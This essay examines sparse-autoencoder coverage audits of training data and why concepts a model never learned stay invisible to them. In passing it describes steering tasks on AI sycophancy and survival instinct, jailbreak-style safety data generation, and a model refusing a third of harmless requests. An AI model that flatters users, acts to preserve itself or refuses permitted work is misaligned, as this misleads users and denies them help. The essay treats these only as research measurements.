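# The missing-feature problem: why coverage measured in a model's own features cannot reveal concepts it never learned

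## Features, dictionaries and three ways a concept can be missing

A coverage audit measures how varied a text dataset is by checking which of a language model's features it activates. Features are patterns the model uses internally, and the auditor starts from a list of them, each with a short label such as "questions about burglary". The auditor runs the dataset through the model and reports the features that none of the texts activate as gaps to fill. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores a dataset this way against anchor data, a larger body of text that stands in for the target task.

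The list of features used to measure coverage comes from the model itself. A concept here is any regularity in the world or in text that a task may depend on, whether or not a model represents it. A concept that the model never learned has no feature on the list, so a dataset with no examples of it can still score 100% on coverage. Other gaps do show up in an audit. Telling the gaps apart requires knowing how researchers obtain the list and how much has to go right before a concept gets onto it.

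### How a sparse autoencoder produces the list

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) combines this with the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more concepts than its activations have numbers by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Both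 remain hypotheses. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) points to circular representations in two well-known models that no single direction captures.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that searches for these directions. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, save the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation x from a few parts. Its first half, the encoder, computes one number per feature:

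fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so feature i is either off or on with some strength. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active features to get a reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over the saved activations, with each direction dᵢ scaled to length one:

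‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with feature activity and so encourages the SAE to explain each activation with few features. This suits text because any one sentence involves only a few concepts. A larger λ strengthens the penalty. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token.

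Training an SAE produces a fixed set of directions called a dictionary, and each direction is a feature. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Li and colleagues use a far smaller dictionary for their audits, with 65,536 features and 20 active at a time. The SAE learns these features without labels. A person or another language model labels each one afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

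Notice what the loss is about. The target is x, the model's own activation, and neither term refers to a task or to the world outside the model. So a flawless SAE would give a flawless inventory of the activations and nothing beyond that. (Real ones fall short even of this: the leftover, x − x̂, is what Engels and colleagues call dark matter.)

### Three senses of "missing"

Korean has a slang word, gapbunssa (갑분싸), for the moment when a conversation suddenly goes quiet and awkward. It keeps one syllable from each of three words, and *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) cites it as an example of how Korean forms new vocabulary. Suppose a company wants a model to follow Korean group chats, and audits the dataset it plans to train on. The relevant concept is that these three syllables mean a sudden awkward silence, which is narrower and much less common than the concept of awkwardness in general.

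The company's dataset contains no message with the word. If the model represents gapbunssa and the dictionary has a feature for it, the audit lists that feature because it never fires on the dataset. This is an *uncovered feature*, one that is in the dictionary but that the audited dataset does not activate. Li and colleagues call it a "missing feature", which is a reasonable name if it is used only for this case. The company can fix the gap by writing some messages that use the word.

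Suppose the model can define gapbunssa, but no entry in the dictionary corresponds to it. Gapbunssa is then an *omitted concept*, one that the model represents and the dictionary lacks. The audit cannot list it, and covering the concept by adding messages with the word would not change the score. A larger or differently trained dictionary might reveal the gap.

Or the model may have learned nothing about the word gapbunssa during training, which makes it an *unlearned concept*. No direction in the activations represents it, so no dictionary of those activations can contain it, no matter how large the dictionary is or how many SAEs the company trains.

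### Where a concept drops out

To count in an audit, a concept has to survive six steps. The table follows gapbunssa through them.

| Step | How the word can drop out | What is then missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World to the model's training data | It spread after the developers gathered their text, or in chats they never collected | Unlearned concept |
| Model's training data to the model's representation | It occurs, but too rarely for the model to retain it | Unlearned concept |
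| Model's representation to the SAE's training data | The text used to train the SAE never contains it | Omitted concept |
| SAE's training data to the dictionary | It occurs there, but the SAE gives it no entry | Omitted concept |
| Dictionary to the list after labelling and filtering | The labeller misdescribes its feature or rates it irrelevant to the task | A feature the audit has thrown away |
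| Filtered list to the audited dataset | No message in the dataset activates its feature | Uncovered feature |

The fifth row fits none of the three terms, because the feature exists but the audit no longer checks whether the dataset activates it.

New words make the losses before and during model training easy to see. Kim and colleagues collected 4,271 Korean neologisms, dated each one, and asked 21 models to define them. Given only the word, the 13 proprietary models defined on average 34.7% of the words that appeared before their training cutoff and 11.1% of those that appeared after it. The later figure can be above zero because some new words are guessable from their parts and the dates are approximate. The earlier figure matters more to an auditor, because it means the models failed to define about two thirds of the words already in use when the developers gathered their text. However,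 a model that cannot define a word may still represent it. Given a sentence with a gap and four candidates to fill it, models chose correctly 85.9% of the time for words they could not define, although Kim and colleagues rightly treat this as weaker evidence because the sentence provides so many clues.

Even frequent exposure does not guarantee learning. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed short biographies of 320,000 invented people into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 25% of the mix or less. Above 30%, recall began to climb. At a 20% share, recall was still close to zero even after much longer training, in which the model saw each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues argue that training uses a model's limited capacity where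 it lowers the total loss most, and that below a certain share, learning the biographies lowers it less than learning other text does. Larger models have lower thresholds. Invented biographies are probably a harsh test, since nothing else in the training text helps with them, but the same jump appeared when the model had to learn a skill, calculating the slope between two points. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent empirical work shows a similar pattern, with performance falling more than proportionally as knowledge gets rarer. An auditor who finds gapbunssa in the model's training text therefore still doesn't know whether the model learned it.

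The next two losses arise in making the dictionary. An SAE learns only from the activations it is trained on, and researchers often collect these from a narrower range of text than the model was trained on. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on text that included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Li and colleagues used about 711,000 queries from collections of instructions and chats. Two of those collections, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, also supply anchor data, so the anchors used to measure coverage have some of the same gaps as the dictionary. A dictionary also transfers imperfectly to unfamiliar text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and finds that real SAEs meet them on their own training data but increasingly fail them as the test data becomes less similar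 to it.

Text from outside the model's range can cause the opposite problem. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulSAE* that it can produce "fake features", entries that reflect quirks of the SAE's training data and misrepresent what the model does. They also measured how much a dictionary depends on chance by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. On the small model GPT-2, a little over half the features in one dictionary had a close match in the other, compared with about one in ten on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that mismatch may come from dictionaries dividing the same concept differently, but a borderline concept clearly isn't guaranteed an entry.

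Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a feature. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, then searched their largest dictionary and found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. For animals, foods, cities and chemical elements, they found that a dictionary becomes more likely than not to include a concept when the concept's frequency in the training text is about one divided by the number of working features, meaning those that ever fire. A dictionary would therefore need around a billion working features before it was likely to include a word that appears once in a billion tokens.

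Adding features doesn't necessarily add the missing concepts, either. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), larger SAEs may use their extra entries for narrower combinations of concepts they already represent, because that improves sparsity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two concepts always occur together in the SAE's data, reconstruction alone gives no reliable way to separate them. If every gapbunssa in the data came with the same laughing emoji, one feature might well represent both.

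We can't tell which way a concept is missing just from its lack of a dictionary entry. We know the boroughs are omitted concepts only because Templeton and colleagues asked the model about them. They had no such check for the link with frequency. Their SAE training text closely resembled Claude's own, so they could not tell whether a rare concept lacked a feature because it appeared too seldom in the SAE's training text or in the model's. They also note that a model can represent a concept through several broader features at once, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City, so the lack of a dedicated entry doesn't mean that the reconstruction has lost the information.

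Labelling also removes concepts. Li and colleagues show GPT-4o mini the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, each at most 32 tokens long, and ask for a summary. The labeller may answer "Cannot Tell". It also rates the feature's relevance to the task, and Li and colleagues drop any feature rated below "Maybe". But the labeller has its own training cutoff. Kim and colleagues tested the full GPT-4o, not the mini version. Given one sentence of usage, it defined 45.2% of the Korean neologisms from before its cutoff and 31.6% of the later ones. Ten passages should help more than one sentence does, though a feature for gapbunssa could still get a label like "informal Korean" and fail the relevance test.

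### Unlearned by the model, unknown to the researcher

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts, which seems to offer a solution to the missing-feature problem. The paper aims to explain why SAEs have such a mixed record. They tend to lose to simple baselines when the researcher names the concept in advance, as in "does this text mention dogs?" In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, a classifier that used SAE features did no better than one that used the model's activations directly. SAEs do well when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. They have revealed properties of headlines that predict how many readers click, and they have shown that a model writing a couplet already represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it starts the second line.

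Peng and colleagues explain in a footnote that the "unknown" concepts SAEs find are ones the researcher cannot name beforehand, though the model may well store them already. An auditor who has never heard of gapbunssa could discover it in the dictionary of a model that learned it from Korean forums, but even someone who uses the word every day will not find it in the dictionary of a model that never learned it. What the researcher doesn't know is independent of what the model doesn't know, so finding concepts new to the researcher is no evidence that SAEs can reveal concepts an audit overlooks because the model never learned them.

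Peng and colleagues explain that SAEs do worse at detecting known concepts because a reconstruction contains less information about a token than the activation it came from. Since reconstruction only loses information, it cannot add a concept that was never in the activation.

The word gapbunssa never appears in the dataset of the company with the Korean chats, and before the audit the company cannot know which of the six steps first lost it. Which of these losses can the company detect by counting the model's own features?

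## How coverage audits decide what a dataset lacks

A coverage audit needs a rule for deciding whether a dataset activates a feature, and a list of features that the dataset should activate. An audit can only report missing features that are on its list, so the list largely determines what the company with the Korean chats could find out. Three published audits use different lists. Li and colleagues list the task-relevant features that fire on anchor data. The Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, uses no anchor data in *Qwen-Scope* and lists every feature that another language model rates as relevant. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, start with the entire dictionary and look for features that benchmarks, the standard tests of language models, leave out.

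### From texts to a coverage score

Li and colleagues call their measure Feature Activation Coverage, or FAC. They apply it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, using the activations halfway through its layers. The SAE gives an activation for each feature at each token. FAC reduces these to one number per feature per text by taking the highest:

gᵢ(x) = maxₜ zᵢ(x, t)

Here zᵢ(x, t) is the activation of feature i at token t of text x. The maximum is used because an average would dilute a single use of gapbunssa in a long conversation. The calculation skips the opening tokens that set up the chat format, because the user didn't write them. A feature counts as active in a text if gᵢ(x) is above a threshold δ, which is zero by default.

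GPT-4o mini's relevance ratings then narrow the dictionary to a set F of task-relevant features. With P for the anchor data and Q for the audited dataset, the score is:

F(P) = the features in F that at least one anchor text activates

F(Q) = the features in F that at least one text in the dataset activates

FAC = |F(Q)| / |F(P)|

The bars stand for the number of features in a set. The list of uncovered features is a set difference, meaning everything in F(P) that is not in F(Q):

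F_miss = F(P) \ F(Q)

Suppose 500 relevant features fire on the anchor data, and the dataset activates 450 of them and no other relevant features. FAC is then 90%, and the list of missing features has 50 entries. If the dataset also activated 50 relevant features that never fire on the anchor data, FAC would rise to 100%, but the same 50 features would still be missing. FAC is the ratio of the two sets' sizes and doesn't measure how far they overlap, so the list is a more reliable guide for an auditor than the score.

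An audit that uses anchor data can also miss a concept because the anchors don't contain it. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for gapbunssa and the labeller rates it relevant. If no anchor text contains the word, the feature is not in F(P), so FAC doesn't list it as missing even though the company's dataset never activates it. The anchors for the toxicity task were 8,637 examples from the HH-RLHF collection, so a relevant feature had to activate on at least one of them for FAC to list it as missing.

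Li and colleagues checked the relevance ratings in two ways. Two graduate-level annotators reviewed a sample of the features that GPT-4o mini had accepted, and both judged the feature relevant in 84% to 86% of cases, depending on the task. This check could catch wrongly accepted features, but the annotators saw none of the rejected ones, and a gapbunssa feature labelled "informal Korean" would probably have been rejected. Li and colleagues also flipped 20% of the relevance labels at random and repeated the whole procedure. The final score on toxicity detection fell from 62.60 to 59.69, a fairly small loss. However, random errors are spread over the whole dictionary, while a labeller that doesn't know Korean slang would concentrate its errors on features for that slang and could remove them all.

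### Writing texts for the uncovered features

FAC is the first half of a procedure for making training data. For each uncovered feature, Li and colleagues have a language model write new texts in two steps. In the first step, the language model writes a few candidate texts from the feature's description. The SAE measures how strongly each candidate activates the feature, and the procedure keeps the strongest and the weakest as a contrasting pair. In the second step, the language model receives the description and both texts and writes more candidates. The procedure discards any that fail to activate the feature and keeps the highest-ranked of the rest. For example, one feature in their toxicity audit fires on passages about cheating in exams, and one of the texts kept for it was "how do people cheat on tests without getting in trouble?"

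The contrasting pair helps. On toxicity detection, the starting data left 214 relevant features uncovered. Texts written straight from the descriptions activated 69.6% of them, and the two-step texts activated 81.8%, which is 175 of the 214. (The coverage percentages that Li and colleagues report for synthetic data all match this pattern: they are shares of the features that were originally uncovered, so they say nothing about the features that the starting data already covered.)

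These percentages depend heavily on δ, the threshold for how strong an activation must be to count. When δ rises from 0 to 1, the share of gaps filled by the same two-step texts drops from 81.8% to 45.8%, and at 2 it drops to 40.7%. Li and colleagues also tried different thresholds when choosing which features to target. Toxicity detection improved as δ rose from 1 to 2, which they attribute to the removal of weak, noisy activations, and got worse at 4, where few targets remained.

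By default, the audited model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also writes the new texts. Its own features are then used to select which texts to keep. Generation starts from a feature's description, so it cannot target a concept that has no feature.

### Whether covering features improves a model

Li and colleagues derive a theoretical bound on a trained model's error to motivate FAC, but the practical evidence for it comes from experiments on four tasks. In toxicity detection, a classifier identifies harmful requests among 2,853 real user queries, 7.33% of them toxic. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the classifier ranks toxic queries above harmless ones. In reward modelling, a model predicts which of two replies people prefer. Behaviour steering adds a vector to the model's activations to make it more or less sycophantic, or more or less inclined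 to protect its own survival. The score is the difference in accuracy between adding the vector and subtracting it. Instruction following uses AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and the score is how often the model's answers win.

Every method produced the same number of synthetic texts for a given task. The table shows the results and the correlation between FAC and the task score.

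| Task | Features uncovered at the start | Correlation with FAC | Baseline score | Best other synthetic data | FAC-guided data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity detection | 214 | 0.95 | 38.97 | 58.83 | 62.60 |
| Reward modelling | 312 | 0.85 | 62.90 | 72.75 | 76.22 |
| Steering: sycophancy | 5 | 0.88 | 16.67 | 21.33 | 40.67 |
| Steering: survival instinct | 7 | 0.79 | −2.00 | 23.33 | 40.00 |
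| Instruction following (win rate) | 2,004 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 11.06 | 21.26 |

FAC-guided data gives the best results on every task. Its lead over other synthetic data is more informative than its gain over the baseline, because Li and colleagues report the same toxicity baseline for two ways of training the classifier, one of which changes far more of the model. Some of the rise from 38.97 to 62.60 on the toxicity task may therefore come from the training method.

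The steering results are weaker evidence than the others. Coverage can take only six values because there are five uncovered features, and the synthetic data for this task consisted of only three examples. The scores of several rival methods also varied greatly between runs.

For instruction following, about 2,000 FAC-guided synthetic texts gave a win rate comparable to that of 300,000 examples from MAGPIE, an earlier method for generating instructions. Li and colleagues took the MAGPIE result from its original paper. When they generated a MAGPIE dataset the same size as their own, it reached a win rate of 6.65%, against 21.26% for the FAC-guided data.

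Across the synthetic toxicity datasets, activating more of the relevant features went with better results. Conventional diversity measures did not show the same pattern. The share of distinct words correlated negatively with AUPRC (−0.58), as did the variety of grammatical patterns (−0.66). Measures based on the spread of text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, correlated weakly and inconsistently. But these correlations can't separate the effect of coverage from the many other differences between datasets made with different generation methods, such as the quality of the writing.

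A better test changes only coverage. Li and colleagues wrote texts for 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the uncovered toxicity features, and in one version they kept the total at 200 texts so that higher coverage did not mean more data. AUPRC rose with coverage in both versions. When they trained only the final classification layer, AUPRC was 45.60 with texts for 30% of the features and 49.12 with texts for all of them. Adding texts without adding features helped much less. Weighting features by how often or how strongly they fire also had little benefit. AUPRC was 61.74 and 63.01 with the weighted versions, and 62.60 with the simple count.

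They then tested whether SAE features were necessary. One alternative grouped the model's raw activations into clusters and wrote texts for the clusters that the dataset underrepresented, which raised AUPRC from 38.97 to 45.57. Writing texts for randomly chosen SAE features raised it to 50.61, and targeting the relevant features that the dataset lacked raised it to 62.60. We don't know how much of the last 12 points comes from filling gaps and how much from staying on topic, because a randomly chosen feature may be irrelevant to the task or already covered by the dataset. A fairer comparison would have used relevant features that the dataset already covered.

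Dictionary size made little difference to AUPRC, which was 59.74 with 16,384 features, 62.60 with 65,536 and 62.67 with 131,072. The scores may have leveled off because the middle dictionary already contained everything relevant to toxicity. They would also level off if the extra entries split concepts that the dictionary already had, or if the remaining useful concepts were ones the model had never learned.

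Li and colleagues ran the audit a second time. They trained a classifier on a first round of synthetic data, which gave an AUPRC of 61.08, then searched the trained model for uncovered features and found 113. A second round of synthetic texts activated 72 of these and AUPRC rose to 64.18, so the first round had not filled all the useful gaps. They describe the second round as correcting "feature-level blind areas", which is accurate if "blind" means that the data fails to activate a known feature.

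The method did much less for reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 83.78% to 84.53%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it stayed at 12.21%. Two other models of similar size gained between 0.3 and 1.5 points on each test. The small gain on GSM8K may be because the model already solves most of the problems, but that can't explain the result on LiveCodeBench. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on computations spread over many layers, which a dictionary for one layer does not capture. If so, the audit can show good coverage of a task while checking only part of what the model needs for it.

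### A list without anchor data

The Qwen Team uses a similar procedure to improve how its model Qwen3-8B handles harmful requests. The SAE reads the 30th of the model's 36 layers and has about 65,000 features. The team trained it on text sampled from its own pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. Outside researchers rarely have access to such data, and using it lowers the chance that the SAE misses a concept only because its training text contained no examples.

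A judge model reads a description of each feature and scores how useful the feature is for safety training, from 0 to 1. Features that score above a cutoff form the target inventory T. The coverage of a dataset D is the share of T that it activates:

Cov(D) = (number of features in T that at least one text in D activates) / |T|

Unlike FAC, this measure doesn't require a feature to fire on anchor data. A relevant feature belongs to T, and so counts as a gap, even if no available safety text activates it. If the company with the Korean chats had a feature for gapbunssa, this version of the audit could list it even if none of the company's reference texts contained the word, provided the judge recognised the feature as relevant.

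To fill the gaps, the team turns each target feature's description into a direct request and then rewrites it in the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. A language model writes the desired reply, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and a normal answer if it isn't. The team keeps an example only if it activates the target feature.

The resulting dataset covered 99.74% of the target features. With the same number of examples, unguided synthetic safety data and ordinary samples from existing safety data each left a substantial part of the list uncovered. Coverage close to 100% is largely to be expected, though, because the procedure writes texts for each feature and keeps the ones that activate it. High coverage means that the generator could write a suitable text for almost every feature in T, but Cov(D) does not measure whether T contains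 every concept that matters for safety.

The more useful evidence is how the model behaved after training. All four versions in this table also received the same general instruction data.

| Safety data used in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 unguided synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
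| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-guided synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 examples, the feature-guided mixture came within a point of the result for 120,000 real ones. Safety accuracy gives equal weight to blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the entire gain here comes from the latter. The model trained on feature-guided data complied with harmful requests slightly more often than the models trained on the same amount of other data. Answering more harmless requests is still an improvement, since a model that refuses a third of them is not very useful. But the team's stated aim was to extend refusals to rare kinds of unsafe request, and these totals do not show that it did.

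The Qwen Team calls coverage a proxy that "does not guarantee improved downstream behavior", so it also measured the trained model. It says the method is meant to reinforce "concepts the model already knows" but does not yet act on reliably. This fits the usual view of safety training, in which the model has picked up the concept of a harmful request from its pretraining data and only needs to learn to refuse. It makes less sense for the Korean chats, where the model may have no concept of gapbunssa to reinforce.

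Together, the experiments by Li and colleagues and the Qwen Team are good evidence that training data which covers more of the relevant features in a dictionary improves a model on tasks like these. The models they trained on such data all had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the gains on reasoning were slight. None of the experiments included a concept the researchers knew the model lacked, so we can't tell from the results how much such a concept would matter.

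### Auditing benchmarks

The Qwen Team uses the same counting to estimate how repetitive a benchmark is, based on the features its questions activate. If a small random sample of questions activates most of those features, the remaining questions probably add little. The team compared this estimate with one that takes more computation, which is based on how small a sample can be and still rank 26 versions of a model in the same order as the full benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, the two estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85.

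The team also compares benchmarks with each other. Of the features that GSM8K activates, 63% also fire on MATH, a collection of competition problems, while only 10% of MATH's features fire on GSM8K. The team concludes that anyone who already uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That may be right for ranking models, but the comparison can't detect differences between the benchmarks in concepts the model doesn't represent.

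Bohacek and colleagues use features to find what benchmarks leave out and where models fail. They call their method Competency Gaps, and they refer to every dictionary entry as a "concept", although in the terms used here these are features. For each question i in a benchmark, the method averages a feature's activation over the tokens of the question, which gives a number s(c, i) for feature c. The coverage of feature c in benchmark b is then:

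coverage(b, c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) / (the average of this sum over all features in the dictionary)

A value of 1 means the benchmark activates the feature as much as the average feature. Bohacek and colleagues average this value over a group of benchmarks and call a feature missing if the result is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. A "missing" feature may therefore still fire occasionally. FAC, at its default threshold, would count the same feature as covered after one weak activation.

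They applied this to ten benchmarks in maths, reasoning, factual knowledge, ethics and bias, using a dictionary of more than 45,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Coverage was very uneven. One of the best-covered features was "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". The ten benchmarks together missed 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary. These included "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and several about the assistant itself, such as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Some of the gaps about the assistant may arise because the method scores the input text, which in benchmarks is mostly questions, while an assistant explains itself in its answers.

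Individual benchmarks missed far more, with nine of the ten lacking at least 30% of the features. This is not necessarily a fault, since a maths test has no reason to mention cookery. To find the gaps that matter, Bohacek and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to select the missing features that belonged within each benchmark's scope. For Social IQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, it selected "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody".

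The method also looks for model gaps, which are features associated with wrong answers. If m(i) is the model's score on question i, from 0 to 1, then its score for feature c is:

performance(b, c) = Σᵢ m(i) · s(c, i) / Σᵢ s(c, i)

A model's performance on a feature is an average of its scores in which questions that activate the feature more strongly count for more. Suppose two questions activate a feature for cooking times, one with strength 0.3 and the other with strength 0.1. If the model gets only the first one right, its performance on cooking times is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did well on features related to programming and expressing eagerness to help, and badly on features for palindromes, dates and durations, and politely refusing requests. Some of these weaknesses were already known, which Bohacek and colleagues take as evidence that the method works. They also warn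 that a low score might mean only that a feature tends to appear in difficult questions.

Since m(i) depends on the right answers, this part of the method does use information from outside the model. Questions about a concept the model never learned could lower its scores, but the method would attribute those failures to whichever features the questions activated. A wrong answer about gapbunssa might lower the scores for informal Korean and for awkward conversations, and the results would not show that this word caused the error.

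The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, extends the tests to five models and more than a dozen benchmarks. One of the added results can be checked without using features. The method found that compilation and computer security were among the least covered topics in SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in software projects. The list of projects confirms this gap, since none of the 12 is a compiler or a security tool. The scores were also stable when Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions. This shows that the scores don't depend on a few questions, but every repetition used the same dictionary, so it could not reveal anything the dictionary lacked.

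Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In a footnote near the start of the paper, they write that their method can detect gaps only for concepts "represented in the SAE space", and that more representative SAEs improve coverage of concepts. A more representative SAE helps only with concepts that the model has learned but the SAE omits. In the limitations section, they separately note that concepts absent from the model are "by construction invisible" to the method.

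## Why an unlearned concept cannot lower the score

The limit that Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge also applies to FAC and the Qwen Team's coverage measure, because these measures all count only entries in a dictionary.

### Counting inside the dictionary

Both sets in FAC's ratio, F(Q) and F(P), contain only features from the dictionary. An unlearned concept has no entry there, so it belongs to neither set. The task could depend on one such concept or on a thousand, and the score would be the same. It also makes no difference whether the dataset contains examples of the concept, provided that those examples activate the same features as other texts do. (That condition matters, and it does not always hold.)

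Suppose 200 relevant features fire on the anchor data and the dataset activates 190 of them, so FAC is 95%. Suppose the task also depends on 20 concepts the model never learned, including gapbunssa. If each feature stands for exactly one concept, which is a simplification, the task involves 220 concepts. The table compares FAC with the share of all 220 concepts that the dataset covers.

| Dataset | FAC | Share of all 220 concepts |
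| --- | --- | --- |
| Activates 190 features, has none of the 20 unlearned concepts | 95% (190/200) | 86% (190/220) |
| Activates 190 features, has 19 of the 20 | 95% (190/200) | 95% (209/220) |
| Activates all 200 features, has none of the 20 | 100% (200/200) | 91% (200/220) |

The last row is what the company gets if it writes texts for every gap on the audit's list and no others. The middle row shows that the score isn't always too high. If a dataset covers c of r relevant features and v of u unlearned concepts, its score is c/r and its true coverage is (c + v)/(r + u). The score is too high whenever the dataset covers a smaller share of the unlearned concepts than of the learned ones (v/u < c/r). That is probably the usual case, since models and small datasets both tend to miss rare concepts. But a company that collects its own group chats might have plenty of words that no model has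 learned, and the audit wouldn't count them.

An auditor cannot correct the score without knowing u, and the audit provides no way to estimate it. The models that Kim and colleagues tested failed to define many established neologisms, so u may not be small.

A company that selects texts by how much they raise FAC also has no reason to include a message with gapbunssa, which would leave FAC unchanged even though it would raise the company's true coverage.

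### Where the concept goes in the theory

Li and colleagues motivate FAC with an upper bound on a trained model's generalisation error, the difference between its average loss on the task and its average loss on the training data. One part of the bound is sampling error, which arises because a dataset is finite. The other is the distribution gap, which measures how much the kind of text in the dataset differs from the kind in the task. Missing concepts are part of the distribution gap.

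The gap is a total variation distance, or TV. For any set of texts, the probability that a task text falls in the set may differ from the probability that a dataset text does, and TV is the largest such difference over all sets. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Li and colleagues then bring in the features. Let Z be the list of feature activations for a text, with P for the task's distribution and Q for the dataset's. Their inequality is:

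TV ≤ √( ½ · ( KL(P_Z ‖ Q_Z) + ε_cond ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It averages ln(P/Q) over the task's distribution, and its unit is the nat. The remaining term is:

ε_cond = the average, over activations z drawn from the task, of KL(P(text | z) ‖ Q(text | z))

We can sort all texts into bins, with two texts in the same bin if they produce exactly the same feature activations. KL(P_Z ‖ Q_Z) compares how the task's texts and the dataset's texts are distributed across the bins, and ε_cond compares how they are distributed within each bin. If no feature reacts to a concept, texts with the concept and texts without it share the same bins, so the entire difference between the task and the dataset on that concept is in ε_cond.

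A calculation shows how large this can be. Suppose gapbunssa occurs in 10% of the task's texts and 0.1% of the dataset's. The texts are otherwise alike, and the features do not react to the word. The bins are then equally full, so KL(P_Z ‖ Q_Z) is 0. For the other term:

ε_cond = 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.001) + 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.999) ≈ 0.461 − 0.094 = 0.367 nats

The true gap is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, well within the inequality's limit of about 0.43. For example, a model that misreads every message with gapbunssa and gets everything else right has an error rate of 0.1% on text like the dataset and 10% on the task, a difference of 9.9 percentage points. If the dataset had no messages with the word, ε_cond would be infinite and the inequality would put no finite limit on the gap, but the feature term would still be 0.

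Li and colleagues try to reduce only the feature term. They call ε_cond "non-optimizable" and acknowledge that it can stay large when the feature term is small, because many different texts can have the same activations. The paper's mathematics therefore allows for unlearned concepts, but they fall under ε_cond, which FAC does not measure.

They do propose a partial remedy, which is to search a large reference corpus for passages that strongly activate the target feature and include them in the prompt that generates new texts. A passage retrieved for an awkwardness feature might happen to contain gapbunssa, so the word could get into the new texts by luck. But this method cannot search for a word that has no feature, and the default generator is the audited model, which would have to copy a word for a concept it never learned.

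Even the feature term is too hard to minimise directly, so Li and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence between two uniform distributions, one over the features in F(P) and the other over those in F(Q). This divergence is infinite if even one feature fires on the anchors but never on the dataset, and 0 if the two sets are identical. In practice they smooth the distributions, which makes the divergence finite and lets it measure partial progress. In the example with 220 concepts, the ten uncovered features make the unsmoothed divergence infinite. Once the company has covered them, the divergence is 0, even though all 20 unlearned concepts are still missing.

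### A proof that SAE coverage is exact

The proof in Li and colleagues' appendix "SAE provides an exact characterization of feature coverage" compares SAE features with clusters of the model's raw activations, where coverage depends on which clusters a dataset reaches. The title alone might suggest that an SAE audit has no blind spot, but the proof only relates SAE features to the model's own activations.

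To compare them, Li and colleagues assign each relevant feature to the cluster that most often contains the anchor texts that activate it. The cluster method then treats a feature as covered if any text in the dataset falls in that feature's cluster. If requests about burglary and requests about shoplifting fall in the same cluster, a dataset with only burglary requests will wrongly count as covering both. Li and colleagues define the merge error as the share of relevant features that the cluster method wrongly counts as covered. The total error also includes features that it wrongly counts as uncovered, so it is at least as large as the merge error and can never be lower than the SAE's error, which is zero.

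But the SAE's error is zero by definition. A feature counts as truly covered if it is in F(Q), and the SAE measures coverage by the same test, so the two cannot disagree. The same proof would work in reverse if we defined true coverage by clusters and assigned each cluster to the feature that fires most often on its texts. The clusters would then be exact, and the SAE would be the approximation, with an error of at least zero. Li and colleagues more or less say this when they describe the clusters' error as relative to "the paper's definition of coverage". Their better argument for SAE features is the experiment in which feature-guided texts beat cluster-guided ones.

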